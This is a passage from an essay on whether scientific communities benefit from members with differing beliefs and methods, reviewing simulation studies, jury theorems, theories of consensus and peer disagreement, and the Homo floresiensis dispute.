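### Copying the most successful theory

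Zollman's simulated people share data, but scientists also borrow each other's ideas, often from whoever seems to be doing best. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations of communities that do this. Each community has 20 to 200 scientists, who study an artificial world where regular patterns are scattered through random noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that she fits to the data she has collected, and from time to time she replaces part of it with part of a colleague's. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the simulated scientists preferred to copy theories that fitted the available data well.

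The researchers had built the world themselves, so they could compare a theory's perceived success (how well it fits the data scientists have collected) with its actual success (how well it fits the world). Theories looked better than they were even when no scientist copied another, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. One reason is that a flexible theory can fit both the pattern and the noise in a small dataset.

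The gap was wider in communities that strongly preferred to copy apparent success. In these communities, scientists who studied the same part of the world also made much more similar predictions. Copying improved the worst theories, worsened the best ones, and hardly changed the average. A hospital might accept that trade-off because it mainly wants to avoid bad treatments, but the trade-off is a poor one for a science that depends on its best theories, since people can ignore the bad ones.

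Louis and Dubova then ran a computer search for the habits that would maximise perceived success. The search arrived at strong copying and very flexible theories. Compared with communities whose habits were chosen at random, communities with these habits ranked at about the 81st percentile for perceived success but only about the 32nd for actual success.

These simulations may exaggerate the harm, because everyone in a community had the same copying habits and held only one theory at a time. Real fields also include people who work independently and people who keep a second idea in reserve. The simulations still suggest that recruiting a varied group may not be enough to keep it varied. A department could hire people with very different ideas and lose most of that variety within a few years if they all copied its most successful member.

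### From drugs to worldviews

The scientists in Zollman's model disagree about one measurable quantity, the success rate of an option. They all know about both options, and they agree on how far each result should change their minds. People with different worldviews often disagree about much more than a success rate.

The model supports the argument against uniform communities in one respect. If all four doctors had started at 40 percent, none of them would ever have tried the new drug. But a shared belief does little harm when it favours the right option. If all four had started at 60 percent, they would have given the new drug to 40 patients in the first round, with only about a 7 percent chance of dropping it afterwards. The community needs someone who finds the new drug promising, whatever her reason.

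A difference in worldview helps inquiry only if it leads people to find different hypotheses promising. Two atheists who trained at different hospitals might disagree more about a new ulcer drug than a Christian and an atheist who trained at the same hospital would.

The model also favors optimists because Zollman made the new option the better one. If the new drug cured only 40 percent of patients, Ada would cure, on average, one fewer patient in every ten for as long as she used it. Most neglected hypotheses are false, so real communities would suffer such losses much more often than they would make a discovery.

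*Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence* (Michelini, Osorio and colleagues, 2023) simulates a deeper disagreement, in which scientists share their evidence but disagree about how strongly it supports a hypothesis, as archaeologists did over early stone tools. The simulated communities sometimes split, and were more likely to split when they shared more data.

In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated chemists who each considered two whole theories of burning, phlogiston and oxygen. Half of the chemists observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and the other half observed how its mass changed. When the two halves told each other only what each theory predicted, those who observed gas came to favour phlogiston and those who observed mass came to favour oxygen. When they also told each other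 how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves settled on oxygen. Their disagreement is closer to a clash of worldviews than one about a success rate would be, but the chemists start with both theories and never have to invent one.

Worldviews can also include beliefs that people refuse to give up, whereas the stubborn people in Zollman's model change their minds if they see enough patients. If staff of the Institute for Creation Research joined a geology department while still bound by their creed, their disagreement with colleagues about the age of the Earth would never end. A geologist who expected to find signs of a huge flood in Washington State, but would have given up the idea if nobody had found a source for the water, would have brought the department transient diversity.

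## Different ways of searching for a solution

The doctors in Zollman's model disagreed about a drug but all tested it in the same way. Researchers can also agree about everything and still use different methods. Suppose two chemists want to make a stronger glue and agree about what makes glue strong. One changes a single ingredient at a time and keeps each change that helps. The other tries recipes unlike those of existing glues. They may well end up with different glues. If most of the benefits that people credit to diverse beliefs come from diverse methods, a community can get those benefits even when its members share the same worldview.

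### A landscape of research approaches

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represent a research topic as a landscape. Each position represents a research approach, which combines a question, instruments, a way of analysing data and background theories for interpreting the data. The height at each position represents the significance of what a scientist would discover with that approach. The landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, mostly flat, with two hills. The simulated scientists start on the flat part and cannot see the hills from a distance.

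A scientist's beliefs help determine where she stands in this landscape, and her method of search is the rule she uses to move. Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules. Lone climbers ignore their colleagues, keep going while the ground rises and turn in a random direction when it falls. Followers look for a higher neighbouring square that somebody has already visited. Mavericks prefer neighbouring squares that nobody has visited.

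Mavericks did far better than the others. Ten of them found the tops of both hills 99 percent of the time, after 80 rounds on average. Ten lone climbers usually found both too, but took about 6,000 rounds, and ten followers never did. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills that the community explored from 17 to 28 percent, and Weisberg and Muldoon thought this was partly because the mavericks had helped followers who were stuck. A community of 400 mavericks explored 90 percent of the hills within 200 rounds. Weisberg and Muldoon still recommended a mixture, because mavericks can't borrow their neighbours' techniques and equipment and so probably cost more, although the model did not include this cost.

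Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the computer code and found mistakes in two of the three rules. On flat ground the lone climbers stood still 98 percent of the time, which explains why they took so long. The program also let followers move to a visited square that was only as high as their own. A follower on flat ground would therefore step onto a new square, step back to the one she had just left, and go back and forth between the two for the rest of the simulation.

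| Ten scientists | Found both peaks, original program | Found both peaks, corrected program | Average rounds when they succeeded, corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone climbers | 95% | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 121 |

In the corrected program, lone climbers did best and mavericks did about as well as followers. Alexander and colleagues also tracked the two groups separately in mixed communities. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the hills without mavericks and 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks' own discoveries accounted for all of the improvement in mixed communities, so there is no sign in this model that they helped the followers.

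Alexander and colleagues then built uniform communities that searched well. In one, everyone turned away from any colleague who got too close and otherwise went straight ahead. Anyone on a hill also had a small chance in each round of guessing the way to the top. Two hundred such scientists found both peaks in 32 rounds on average, compared with 49 for 200 mavericks. The scientists who avoided one another all followed the same rule but spread out over different approaches, much as Kitcher's chemists did when they all wanted the same prize.

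These results depend on the shape of the landscape, and nobody knows what shape a real science's landscape has. On a smooth hill, an approach next to a good one is usually good too. Alexander and colleagues also tried landscapes on which the value of each of a scientist's beliefs depends on her other beliefs. When these dependencies were random, scientists who copied each other's improvements did hardly better than scientists who worked alone, because a change that helped one person often didn't suit another. When the dependencies were more orderly, copying made the search much faster, in one case cutting it from about 990 steps to 215.

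A mixture of methods does help in the revised model of Thoma's *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (2015). She thought the original followers were unrealistic because they spent so much time repeating other people's work. Real followers can build on earlier work without repeating it, as the economist John Hicks did with John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*. Thoma's scientists therefore avoid repetition. Her explorers prefer approaches that are far from anyone else's, while her extractors prefer untried approaches close to the best that others have found.

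Thoma varied how far the scientists could see and move. When they could reach only adjacent squares, groups made up only of explorers did best for most of the search. When they could reach three squares or more, mixed groups did best. At a range of ten squares, mixed groups were also more reliable than groups made up only of extractors, whose progress varied widely from run to run. Extractors at that range were more than four times as productive as explorers, but relied on them to find where to look. Thoma suggests that fame and grants for novel work may make exploring attractive. In her model, a community benefits from explorers only if the extractors hear about their discoveries and can switch to similar work. Extractors who distrusted the explorers would presumably not follow them.

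### A ring of numbers

Hong and Page (2004) made the bolder claim that "diversity trumps ability" in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their simulated searchers look for high numbers on a ring. For example, a ring might have the numbers 3, 5, 4, 6, 1 and 2, going clockwise, with the 2 followed by the 3 again. A searcher who takes steps of one looks at the next number, moves there if it is higher, and repeats until the next number is lower. Searchers who take steps of two or three do the same but look two or three places ahead. The table shows where each searcher stops.

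| Starting number | Steps of one | Steps of two | Steps of three | Steps of one and steps of two, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5.33 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The searcher who takes steps of one does best on her own. From the 3 she moves to the 5 and stops, because the next number is 4. A second searcher like her would stop there too, but one who takes steps of two can look past the 4 to the 6. These two reach the 6 from every starting point if they take turns. The two weaker searchers, who take steps of two and three, do no better as a pair than the best searcher does alone. If they start at the 4, for example, neither can move.

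In the full simulation, the ring had 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100, and each searcher had three step sizes. Hong and Page compared the ten searchers who did best on their own with ten they chose at random. When steps could be up to 20 places long, the best ten reached an average of 93.5 as a group and the random ten reached 96.1. With steps of up to 12 places, the figures were 92.6 and 94.5. The random group's lead shrank to about one point when each group had 20 members.

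Hong and Page also proved a theorem about problems with a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is the best. The theorem has four main conditions.

1. Searchers never move to a worse solution.
2. No searcher finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. From any solution except the best, at least one searcher can find an improvement.
4. One searcher does better on average than each of the others.

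The three searchers on the small ring meet all four conditions. In the theorem, searchers are drawn at random from an unlimited supply of copies of each kind. With probability 1, there is some group size at which a random group does better than an equally large group of the best searchers from a big enough pool. For example, 20 random draws from the three kinds will almost certainly include all three, and a group with all three always reaches the 6. If we draw another 200 and keep the best 20, these will almost certainly all be copies of the searcher who takes steps of one. Together they average 5.33, the same as one alone.

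### Objections to the theorem

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The assumptions guarantee that the random group, which contains every kind of searcher, will find the best solution, and that the "best" group, which contains only copies of a single searcher, will sometimes fail.

Page wrote that employers choosing 200 people from thousands of smart applicants should keep the theorem in mind and seek out difference. Thompson replied that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, because employers can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, and that even if they could, the copies would not behave like copies of a computer program. Ten copies of a house-painting program would all paint the same wall, whereas ten people would probably divide the walls among themselves.

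Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page stated it, because they did not require every solution to have a different value. Without that requirement, the searcher who is supposed to find an improvement might only lead the group to an equally good solution.

The theorem doesn't explain the simulation either. Thompson pointed out that all the searchers get stuck at the second-highest number on the ring unless the highest is within 20 places ahead of it. On a ring of 2,000 random numbers, the highest is that close only about 1 percent of the time, so the third condition nearly always fails.

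Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, adds that under these assumptions a large enough random group always finds the best solution and agrees on it unanimously, which is hard to believe of any real committee. Such a group also always includes the best searcher. Hong and Page justified the fourth condition by saying that it holds whenever all solutions have different values, but Romaniega gives a counterexample. Ties can also arise in the small ring, where the searchers who take steps of two and three have the same average although all six numbers differ. If two searchers tie for best and together always find the best solution, no random group can beat them.

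Romaniega also presents a rival theorem, without copies, in which ability trumps diversity. Together, the two theorems suggest that the choice of assumptions determines whether ability or diversity matters more. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a more modest lesson from Hong and Page's model, that picking the best individuals need not give the best team for every task. It does work for some tasks, such as picking the fastest runners for a relay team. His lesson seems right, and the small ring is enough to show it.

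### Randomness, diversity and expertise

Thompson reproduced the simulation and agreed that the random group does better, but she thought the reason was randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve a program. To test her explanation, she assembled groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than a typical random group.

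Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity, not randomness, explains why diverse groups do better. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, which argues for diverse teams of AI agents, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) attribute this advantage to the wider range of solutions that diverse groups consider.

The two groups Thompson lists from her own simulation support Singer. The ten best searchers have only 10 different step sizes between them, while the ten random searchers have 19 of the possible 20. A group stops only when none of its members' steps leads to a higher number, so the best group stops at a number higher than 10 particular others, and the random group at one higher than 19 others. The highest of 11 random numbers between 0 and 100 averages about 92, and the highest of 20 averages about 95. This difference is close to the one Hong and Page found.

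Hong and Page measure diversity by comparing two searchers' step sizes position by position, so someone who tries steps of 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from someone who tries 9, 5 and 6, even though they use the same three. Ten searchers could get the highest possible score with only 10 step sizes between them, whereas ten random searchers have about 16 on average. Random selection is just an easy way to get a variety of steps. Someone who knew every searcher's steps could choose a group that had all 20 step sizes.

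Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result also depends on the numbers being random. On a random ring, a number can't be predicted from its neighbours, so there is very little for an expert to know. In one of Hong and Page's runs, the best searcher averaged 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. On smoother rings, where neighbouring numbers are similar, Grim and colleagues found that groups of the best searchers did better than random groups. Diverse groups did better again when there were more kinds of searcher to choose from.

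Improving a recipe for steel might be a fairly smooth problem, since a little more carbon usually changes the metal a little. Designing a drug can be much rougher, because moving one atom may make the molecule useless. A steel company might therefore do best to hire the most able metallurgists, while a drug company might have more reason to look for chemists who work in different ways. But the models are too simple to show how much ability either company should give up for variety. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) repeated Hong and Page's work in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

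### When a worldview changes the search

In these models, a different religion or political outlook helps only if it makes people search for solutions differently. Most scientists probably learn their methods from their training rather than their worldview, so a department that wants a new method would do better to ask applicants about their methods than about their beliefs.

A researcher's worldview is more likely to suggest a method when the subject is closely related to it. A sociologist who belongs to a small church might think to count prayer meetings in people's homes, which a secular colleague would miss by counting only attendance at Sunday services. If Borjas and Breznau are right about the immigration experiment, researchers' politics affected how they designed their analyses even when they had the same data and hypothesis. If de Waal is right about primatology, a Buddhist background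 made it easier to study monkeys as individuals. But others can usually copy a method without sharing the worldview behind it, as Western primatologists did. Once they have, the community needs the researcher who introduced it more for new ideas than for that method.

A worldview can also violate an assumption of both models, that everyone agrees about which solutions are better. Suppose that the searcher who takes steps of two has signed a creed that rules out the 6. Before, she could help the best searcher by moving from the 5 to the 6. Now she refuses to take that step, so if the two of them start at the 3, they stop at the 5, as two copies of the best searcher would. A young-Earth creationist in a geology department would similarly reject any explanation that required an old Earth. Less rigid worldviews can cause a milder version of this problem. Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge that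 background beliefs probably influence scientists' judgements about which discoveries are significant.

Hong and Page distinguish between a person's perspective, meaning how she represents a problem, and her method of searching for solutions. They warn that people with different perspectives may have trouble understanding each other's solutions, and suggest that firms may want employees with similar perspectives but different methods. This complicates citing their work in support of mixing worldviews, since a worldview seems more likely to change how someone represents a problem than how she searches for solutions.

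The best arrangement may also depend on the kind of diversity. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports simulations in which people with different abilities did best when they worked next to each other. People with different knowledge did best in the long run when they worked next to others who knew the same things, because this preserved more variety in the community. If differences of worldview behave more like differences of knowledge than differences of ability, placing one believer in every secular department could be a mistake. Each might gradually come to think like her colleagues, whereas a few departments with many believers could keep developing their own ideas and publish them for others to test.

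## What agreement and disagreement among scientists show

If belief in God could have affected a piece of research, readers have more reason to trust a finding published by both a department of believers and a department of atheists than one published by two departments of atheists, because the mixed pair is less likely to have made the same mistake. People outside a field usually can't check its evidence and have to rely on whether the experts agree, so it helps them to know how strongly that agreement supports a finding.

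### Eleven experts and one assumption

Suppose eleven experts answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug is safe, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time, because six or more of them are rarely wrong together. With 101 such experts, the figure is above 99.99 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that if the members of a group are equally reliable, err independently and are right more often than not, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

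Now suppose all eleven assume that rats react to the drug as people do. This assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false, and if it is, they all get the answer wrong. When it is true, each is right 87.5 percent of the time, so each is still right 70 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). But the majority is now right just under 80 percent of the time, and adding more experts who share the assumption cannot raise this above 80 percent.

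| Eleven experts, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right | All eleven agree | They are right when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 92% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| All share the assumption | 80% | 38% | 48% |
| Eight share it, three do not | 80% | 10% | 95% |

When all eleven scientists share the assumption, a unanimous verdict is right slightly less than half the time, because they most often agree unanimously when the assumption has misled them all. A single dissenter would be reassuring, since nobody dissents when the assumption is false.

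Replacing three of the experts with people who don't rely on the assumption hardly affects how often the majority is right, because the other eight can still outvote them. But a unanimous verdict becomes far more trustworthy, because the three would probably have objected if the assumption were false. A small minority with different beliefs can therefore help people who read the verdict, even if it never wins a vote. The example is extreme, since a false assumption rarely misleads everyone who holds it.

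Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a similar limit for shared evidence. However many jurors there are, the majority's reliability can at best approach the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, a thousand sensible jurors who all see the hair may convict, just as twelve would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other causes that people's judgements can have in common, including a shared language, shared methods and a noisy room. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another but does not remove these causes. A shared worldview would be another such cause on any question it affects.

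Agreement within a research team is weaker evidence than the number of names on the paper suggests. In The HPS Podcast episode *Haixin Dang on 'Disagreement in Science'*, Dang, a philosopher, explains that large physics collaborations publish a result when no member objects, and that members face strong pressure to settle or suppress their disagreements. When one collaboration mistakenly reported that neutrinos travelled faster than light, some members thought the team should have looked harder for errors first and did not sign the paper.

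### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller asks what explains a consensus. Its members may agree because they know something, or they may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch. They may also share a bias or the same misleading evidence, or want to look united. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim to be the experts.

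Miller thinks that knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus that meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree.

1. The members share standards of evidence, technical language and a basic picture of what they are studying.
2. Several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring evidence that seems to count against it.
3. The members are socially varied.

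The first condition excludes agreement that is only verbal. For example, the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo produced a document with terms such as "women's empowerment", which each country could interpret in its own way. But the condition does not require people to share a worldview. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, yet they use the same mathematics and expect the same experimental results.

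Miller defends the third condition with a thought experiment in which scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Surveys of patients support this consensus, and so do chemical studies of how smoke changes in the open air. Then we learn that tobacco companies helped to pay for all the studies. The funding may explain why the different kinds of evidence agreed. We would have more confidence in a consensus that included researchers without ties to the industry, and both smokers and non-smokers. Miller compares this diversity with a randomised trial, which guards against influences nobody has thought of as well as obvious ones.

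Social diversity alone is not enough, however, because different biases can lead people to the same conclusion. Miller's example is the old consensus that acid caused ulcers. Many doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, while drug companies had little reason to support a theory that implied a single course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids.

Jacob Stegenga denies that social variety is necessary. As Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga thinks a community can limit bias by considering all the evidence and assessing it with more rigorous methods, and that too much variety makes this harder. His view seems right for measuring the melting point of an alloy, but it is less convincing where experts must use judgement to combine very different kinds of study, as they often do in medicine, because their backgrounds can affect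 that judgement.

The historian Naomi Oreskes has moved closer to Miller's view. In 2007 she defended the consensus on human-caused climate change by showing that the theory had five marks of good science, including successful predictions and support from several kinds of evidence. Miller objects that the consensus then adds no support, since a theory with these marks would be just as credible if only a minority accepted it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, an interview about her later book *Why Trust Science?*, Oreskes instead names five elements of reliable science: consensus, diversity, method, evidence and values. One failure the book discusses, according to Physics World's *a matter of trust*, is the nineteenth-century "limited energy" theory, which supposedly explained why higher education was bad for women. If more women had been in the profession, its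 members would presumably have asked for better evidence.

Agreement within the Institute for Creation Research about the age of the Earth fails Miller's test, because the institute's creed would produce the same agreement whatever the Earth's age. Geologists' agreement that the Earth is old does much better, because it rests on several dating methods and is shared by Christians, Muslims, Hindus and atheists.

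The National Academy's near-agreement about God does less well on Miller's test, because the best predictor of scientists' religiosity is the home they grew up in. The agreement may therefore be better evidence about who becomes a scientist than about God. Miller stresses that a consensus can fail his test and still be true. The Academy's atheists may have excellent arguments, but an outsider would have to examine those arguments rather than rely on how many members are atheists.

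### Sharing a belief because the evidence is good

People may also share a belief because the evidence persuaded them. Chemists agree that water contains hydrogen and oxygen, and nobody thinks chemistry needs members who doubt it. So agreement isn't always a reason for suspicion. But an outsider who sees only that everyone agrees can't tell whether the agreement comes from good evidence or a shared assumption.

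A scientist's agreement supports a claim only to the extent that they were more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that a follower who believes whatever his guru says adds nothing to the guru's opinion, since he would have agreed either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one geologist has a 90 percent chance of accepting a theory if it is true and an 80 percent chance if it is false, because it suits his worldview. His acceptance multiplies the odds that the theory is true by only 1.125. Another geologist dislikes the theory and has a 60 percent chance of accepting it if it is true but only a 10 percent chance if it is false. Her acceptance multiplies the odds by 6, about as much as acceptance by 15 geologists like him, even if they judged independently.

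Agreement is stronger evidence for a conclusion when it comes from people who were reluctant to accept it. Adam Sedgwick's rejection of Noah's flood as an explanation of Europe's gravels matters because he was a clergyman, and Glenn Morton's rejection of a young Earth matters because he had published in its defence. The atheist cosmologists who accepted that the universe had a beginning are better evidence for it than Pope Pius XII was. A uniform community can provide this kind of evidence when its members reach a conclusion they dislike. Their agreement is much less informative when they like the conclusion, because none of them would have been reluctant to accept it.

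### Disagreement between peers

Epistemic peers are people who are about equally able and equally informed on a question. The standard example is two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill and get different answers. David Christensen and Richard Feldman defend the conciliatory view, that each friend should become less confident because both are equally likely to have made the mistake. Peter van Inwagen defends the steadfast view, that each can reasonably keep the original belief. Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position, that people should become less confident unless they have very strong justification for what they believe.

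Conciliation could be bad for research if people work only on what they believe. Suppose the researcher who gives the gout drug a one in five chance of working has 20 colleagues who give it one in a thousand. If everyone moves to the average, they all end up at about 1 percent, well below the 5 percent the foundation requires, and nobody still thinks the drug is promising. However, if all 20 colleagues learned from the same textbook that inflammation is irrelevant, she might reasonably count them as one opinion. The average is then about 10 percent, and the foundation pays for a trial.

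People with different worldviews also disagree about who their peers are. A geologist who met a young-Earth creationist would not settle on an age for the Earth between 6,000 and 4.6 billion years, because she would think he knew less about rocks than she did. He might think she knew less about Scripture. Dormandy, in *The Epistemic Benefits of Religious Disagreement*, warns that like-minded groups judge their beliefs by their own standards and so tend to find little wrong with them. Such a group can dismiss its critics by the same standards. Dormandy therefore does not limit the benefits of disagreement to peers, and argues that committed believers can also learn from outsiders, for example that one of their central beliefs does not imply something they thought it did.

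Scientists are rarely perfect peers, even within one field. De Cruz and De Smedt (2013), in *The value of epistemic disagreement in scientific practice*, suggest a looser standard that counts researchers as peers if they have similar expertise and access to the same published data, even if their training has given them different background knowledge. They apply this standard to the dispute about *Homo floresiensis*, a very small hominin known from fossils found in Indonesia.

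### The bones from Flores

In 2003 excavators at Liang Bua, a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, found most of the skeleton of an adult just over a metre tall, with a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. They later found parts of more than a dozen others like it. The excavators proposed that these were a new species, *Homo floresiensis*, whose ancestors had reached Flores long ago and shrunk, as large mammals often do on islands. Other researchers thought they were members of our own species with a growth disorder that had kept their bodies and brains small.

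Most researchers who thought the bones belonged to a new species came from palaeontology and archaeology, while most who attributed them to a growth disorder had a clinical or genetic background. The first group compared the bones with older fossils, and the second compared them with patients. There were exceptions on both sides, including Dean Falk, an expert on brain anatomy who supported the new species. The excavators stood to gain prestigious publications and funding from a new species, but researchers who had taken no part in the dig also supported their interpretation.

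De Cruz and De Smedt show that the camps interpreted almost every piece of evidence differently.

| Evidence | Interpretation as a new species | Interpretation as a growth disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided face | Layers of earth had squashed the soft bone | The person was ill |
| Primitive wrist bones | They came from an early ancestor | A severe thyroid disorder can produce them |
| Only very small people in the cave | The whole population was small | A community buried people with the disorder together |
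| Stone tools | Simple, with a few blades made by accident | Sophisticated, with deliberate blades |
| Oldest bones about 95,000 years old | Older than any known *Homo sapiens* in Indonesia | Our species had already left Africa |

DNA might have settled the matter, but the cave was too warm and damp to preserve any.

De Cruz and De Smedt claim that the disagreement had three benefits. One is that it led to new evidence, because each side had to convince the other. Dating methods that both sides trusted showed that stone tools on Flores were a million years old. This helped the case for a new species, which needed a long time to evolve there, and it did not depend on how anyone interpreted the bones. Researchers also described very small *Homo sapiens* from the Pacific islands of Palau, who had lived within the last 3,000 years and had some primitive features. That suggested a third possibility,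 that the people of Flores were healthy members of our species descended from larger people.

The dispute also made researchers re-examine old evidence and assumptions. Supporters of the growth-disorder explanation had argued that the brain was too small even for a dwarfed species. In mammals the brain finishes growing before the body does, so an animal that stops growing early should have a large brain for its size. In response, Weston and Lister measured extinct dwarf hippos and found that the hippos' brains had shrunk more than this reasoning predicts.

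The third benefit is less confirmation bias. Supporters of the new-species explanation had not considered that a disorder might explain the wrist bones until their opponents suggested it. Supporters of the disorder explanation had paid little attention to how much the brains of people with such disorders vary in shape.

The evidence for this last benefit is mixed. One camp accused the other of "cherry picking features", and the other replied that its critics had "largely looked for otherness", but De Cruz and De Smedt note that neither seemed to notice its own bias. Individual scientists may have stayed just as biased while their opponents compensated for it. It is also hard to tell how much of the new work the disagreement prompted, since a metre-tall human relative would have attracted a lot of research anyway.

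In *Why disagree?*, Currie makes a better case that disagreement itself mattered. He doubts that a community of scientists who held different views but were indifferent to each other's would have learned as much, because the argument over Flores led researchers to produce a series of studies in response to one another's work. After the work on hippos, for example, Stephen Montgomery compared primates on islands with their mainland relatives and found that relative brain size had risen about as often as it had fallen. Currie suspects that disagreement is this productive only when it leads to a clear line of tests, and that many scientific disputes do not.

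Later finds have counted heavily against the growth disorder explanation. De Cruz and De Smedt had written that fossils from long before our species reached Asia would be decisive evidence for a new species. In 2016 excavators described part of a jaw and six teeth from Mata Menge, another site on Flores. These fossils were about 700,000 years old and came from people at least as small as those in the Liang Bua cave. New dating that year also showed that the bones from the cave were between about 60,000 and 100,000 years old. Many had seemed much younger, so both camps had been interpreting some wrong dates.

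Scientists agree less about where the species came from. In 2017, Currie thought opinion was moving towards a close relative of *Homo habilis*, an early African species with a small brain, and away from the larger-brained *Homo erectus*. But the team that described the Mata Menge fossils thought they looked more like a dwarfed *Homo erectus*.

The case supports the claim that a field can benefit when its members start from different beliefs. But the beliefs in this dispute came from training in fossils or medicine, and De Cruz and De Smedt do not trace any of it to religion or politics.

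### Stubbornness and justified belief

Christensen and Feldman both accept that inquiry may go best when people argue for different views, but they deny that this justifies anyone in believing any of them. Christensen allows that some research might benefit from people with "irrationally high levels of confidence in a variety of pet hypotheses". Similarly, stubborn researchers in Zollman's simulations could help their community while being more confident than their evidence warranted.

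Lougheed (2022), in *The Epistemic Benefits of Diversifying the Philosophy of Religion*, replies that Christensen and Feldman consider only the reasons a person has now. She may also have reasons that depend on evidence she expects to gain later, although she doesn't yet know what it will be. He argues that she has a reason to keep her belief if keeping it makes her more likely to reach the truth eventually. He says that strong conciliationists have never explained why present reasons should matter more. His reply assumes that we should judge beliefs partly by whether holding them leads to truth later.

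I don't think this reply works for belief. Suppose a disagreement with a peer leaves a researcher 50 percent confident in a hypothesis. She plans a test that would raise her confidence to 80 percent if it went well and lower it to 20 percent if it went badly. At 50 percent, she should think the two results equally likely, so she should expect her confidence afterwards to average 50 percent. If she expected the test to raise it on average, she should have raised it already. The prospect of new evidence gives her a good reason to run the test but no reason to be more confident beforehand.

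Lougheed's historical examples do not help much either. He mentions Galileo, Darwin and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who insisted that handwashing saved lives in maternity wards and died before the medical profession accepted it. All three were right about the main point, but to learn whether stubbornness leads to truth, we would also have to count the stubborn people who were wrong, most of whom are not famous.

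But Lougheed also points out that the objection does not refute his main proposal, which is that philosophy of religion should include people with more varied beliefs because the field would learn more. The field could learn more even if some of those people were overconfident. The objection does not refute the argument against uniform communities either, because that argument is about whom a community should admit and does not require any member to be rational.

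### Defending a view without believing it

People may be able to get the benefits of stubbornness without believing irrationally. The philosopher Catherine Elgin suggests that people who disagree can go on accepting their own views, whether or not they still believe them. Philosophers of religion could even divide up the positions that nobody in the field holds.

Lougheed has two doubts about this. He thinks people will defend a view less tenaciously if they accept it without believing it. Mill had the same worry about hearing objections from one's own teachers. Lougheed also thinks that many philosophers of religion care too much about their beliefs to argue seriously for another view.

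Scientists often work from premises they don't believe. Marcus Ross wrote his thesis on mosasaurs that way. Miller gives the example of caloric, the invisible fluid that eighteenth-century scientists used to explain heat. Those who thought it was real could do research with those who only found it convenient. In both cases, though, the doubters worked from a theory that most of their colleagues already used, which made their work easier to publish; it is harder to find scientists who will work from a theory that everyone rejects.

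Lougheed's point about tenacity is serious, but a researcher can get around the problem by committing in advance to a fixed number of trials. In the gout drug example, the researcher who was initially 20 percent confident in the drug gave up on a useful one 1 time in 9. If talking to her colleagues first lowers her confidence to 10 percent, she falls below her 5 percent cutoff as soon as she has had one more bad result than good, and she gives up on a useful drug 1 time in 3. If she instead committed to five trials and went by the majority of the results, she would miss a useful drug only about 1 time in 10, whatever her initial confidence, as long as someone agreed to pay for all five.

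## What happens in mixed and uniform research communities

Simulations and single cases such as the dispute over Flores can show how differences among researchers might help, but not how often they do. Several teams have used databases of theses and papers to ask whether more varied groups do better research. These databases cover millions of researchers, but they mostly record who wrote a paper, what it cites and who cites it, and they do not record what the researchers believe.

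### New combinations in doctoral theses

Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, examined about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They inferred each student's sex and race from their name. To measure novelty, they counted the pairs of scientific concepts that each thesis was the first to link. For example, an early HIV researcher's thesis was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys". The average thesis made nine new links, though half made four or fewer. Later theses took up about half of all new links.

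Women made more new links between concepts than men, and nonwhite students made more than white students, after adjustment for university, discipline and year. But later theses used their links less often. Hofstra and colleagues conclude that other scholars undervalue new ideas from these groups. They also found that women's links were used less partly because they more often joined concepts from distant fields, and later students rarely take up such links, whoever makes them.

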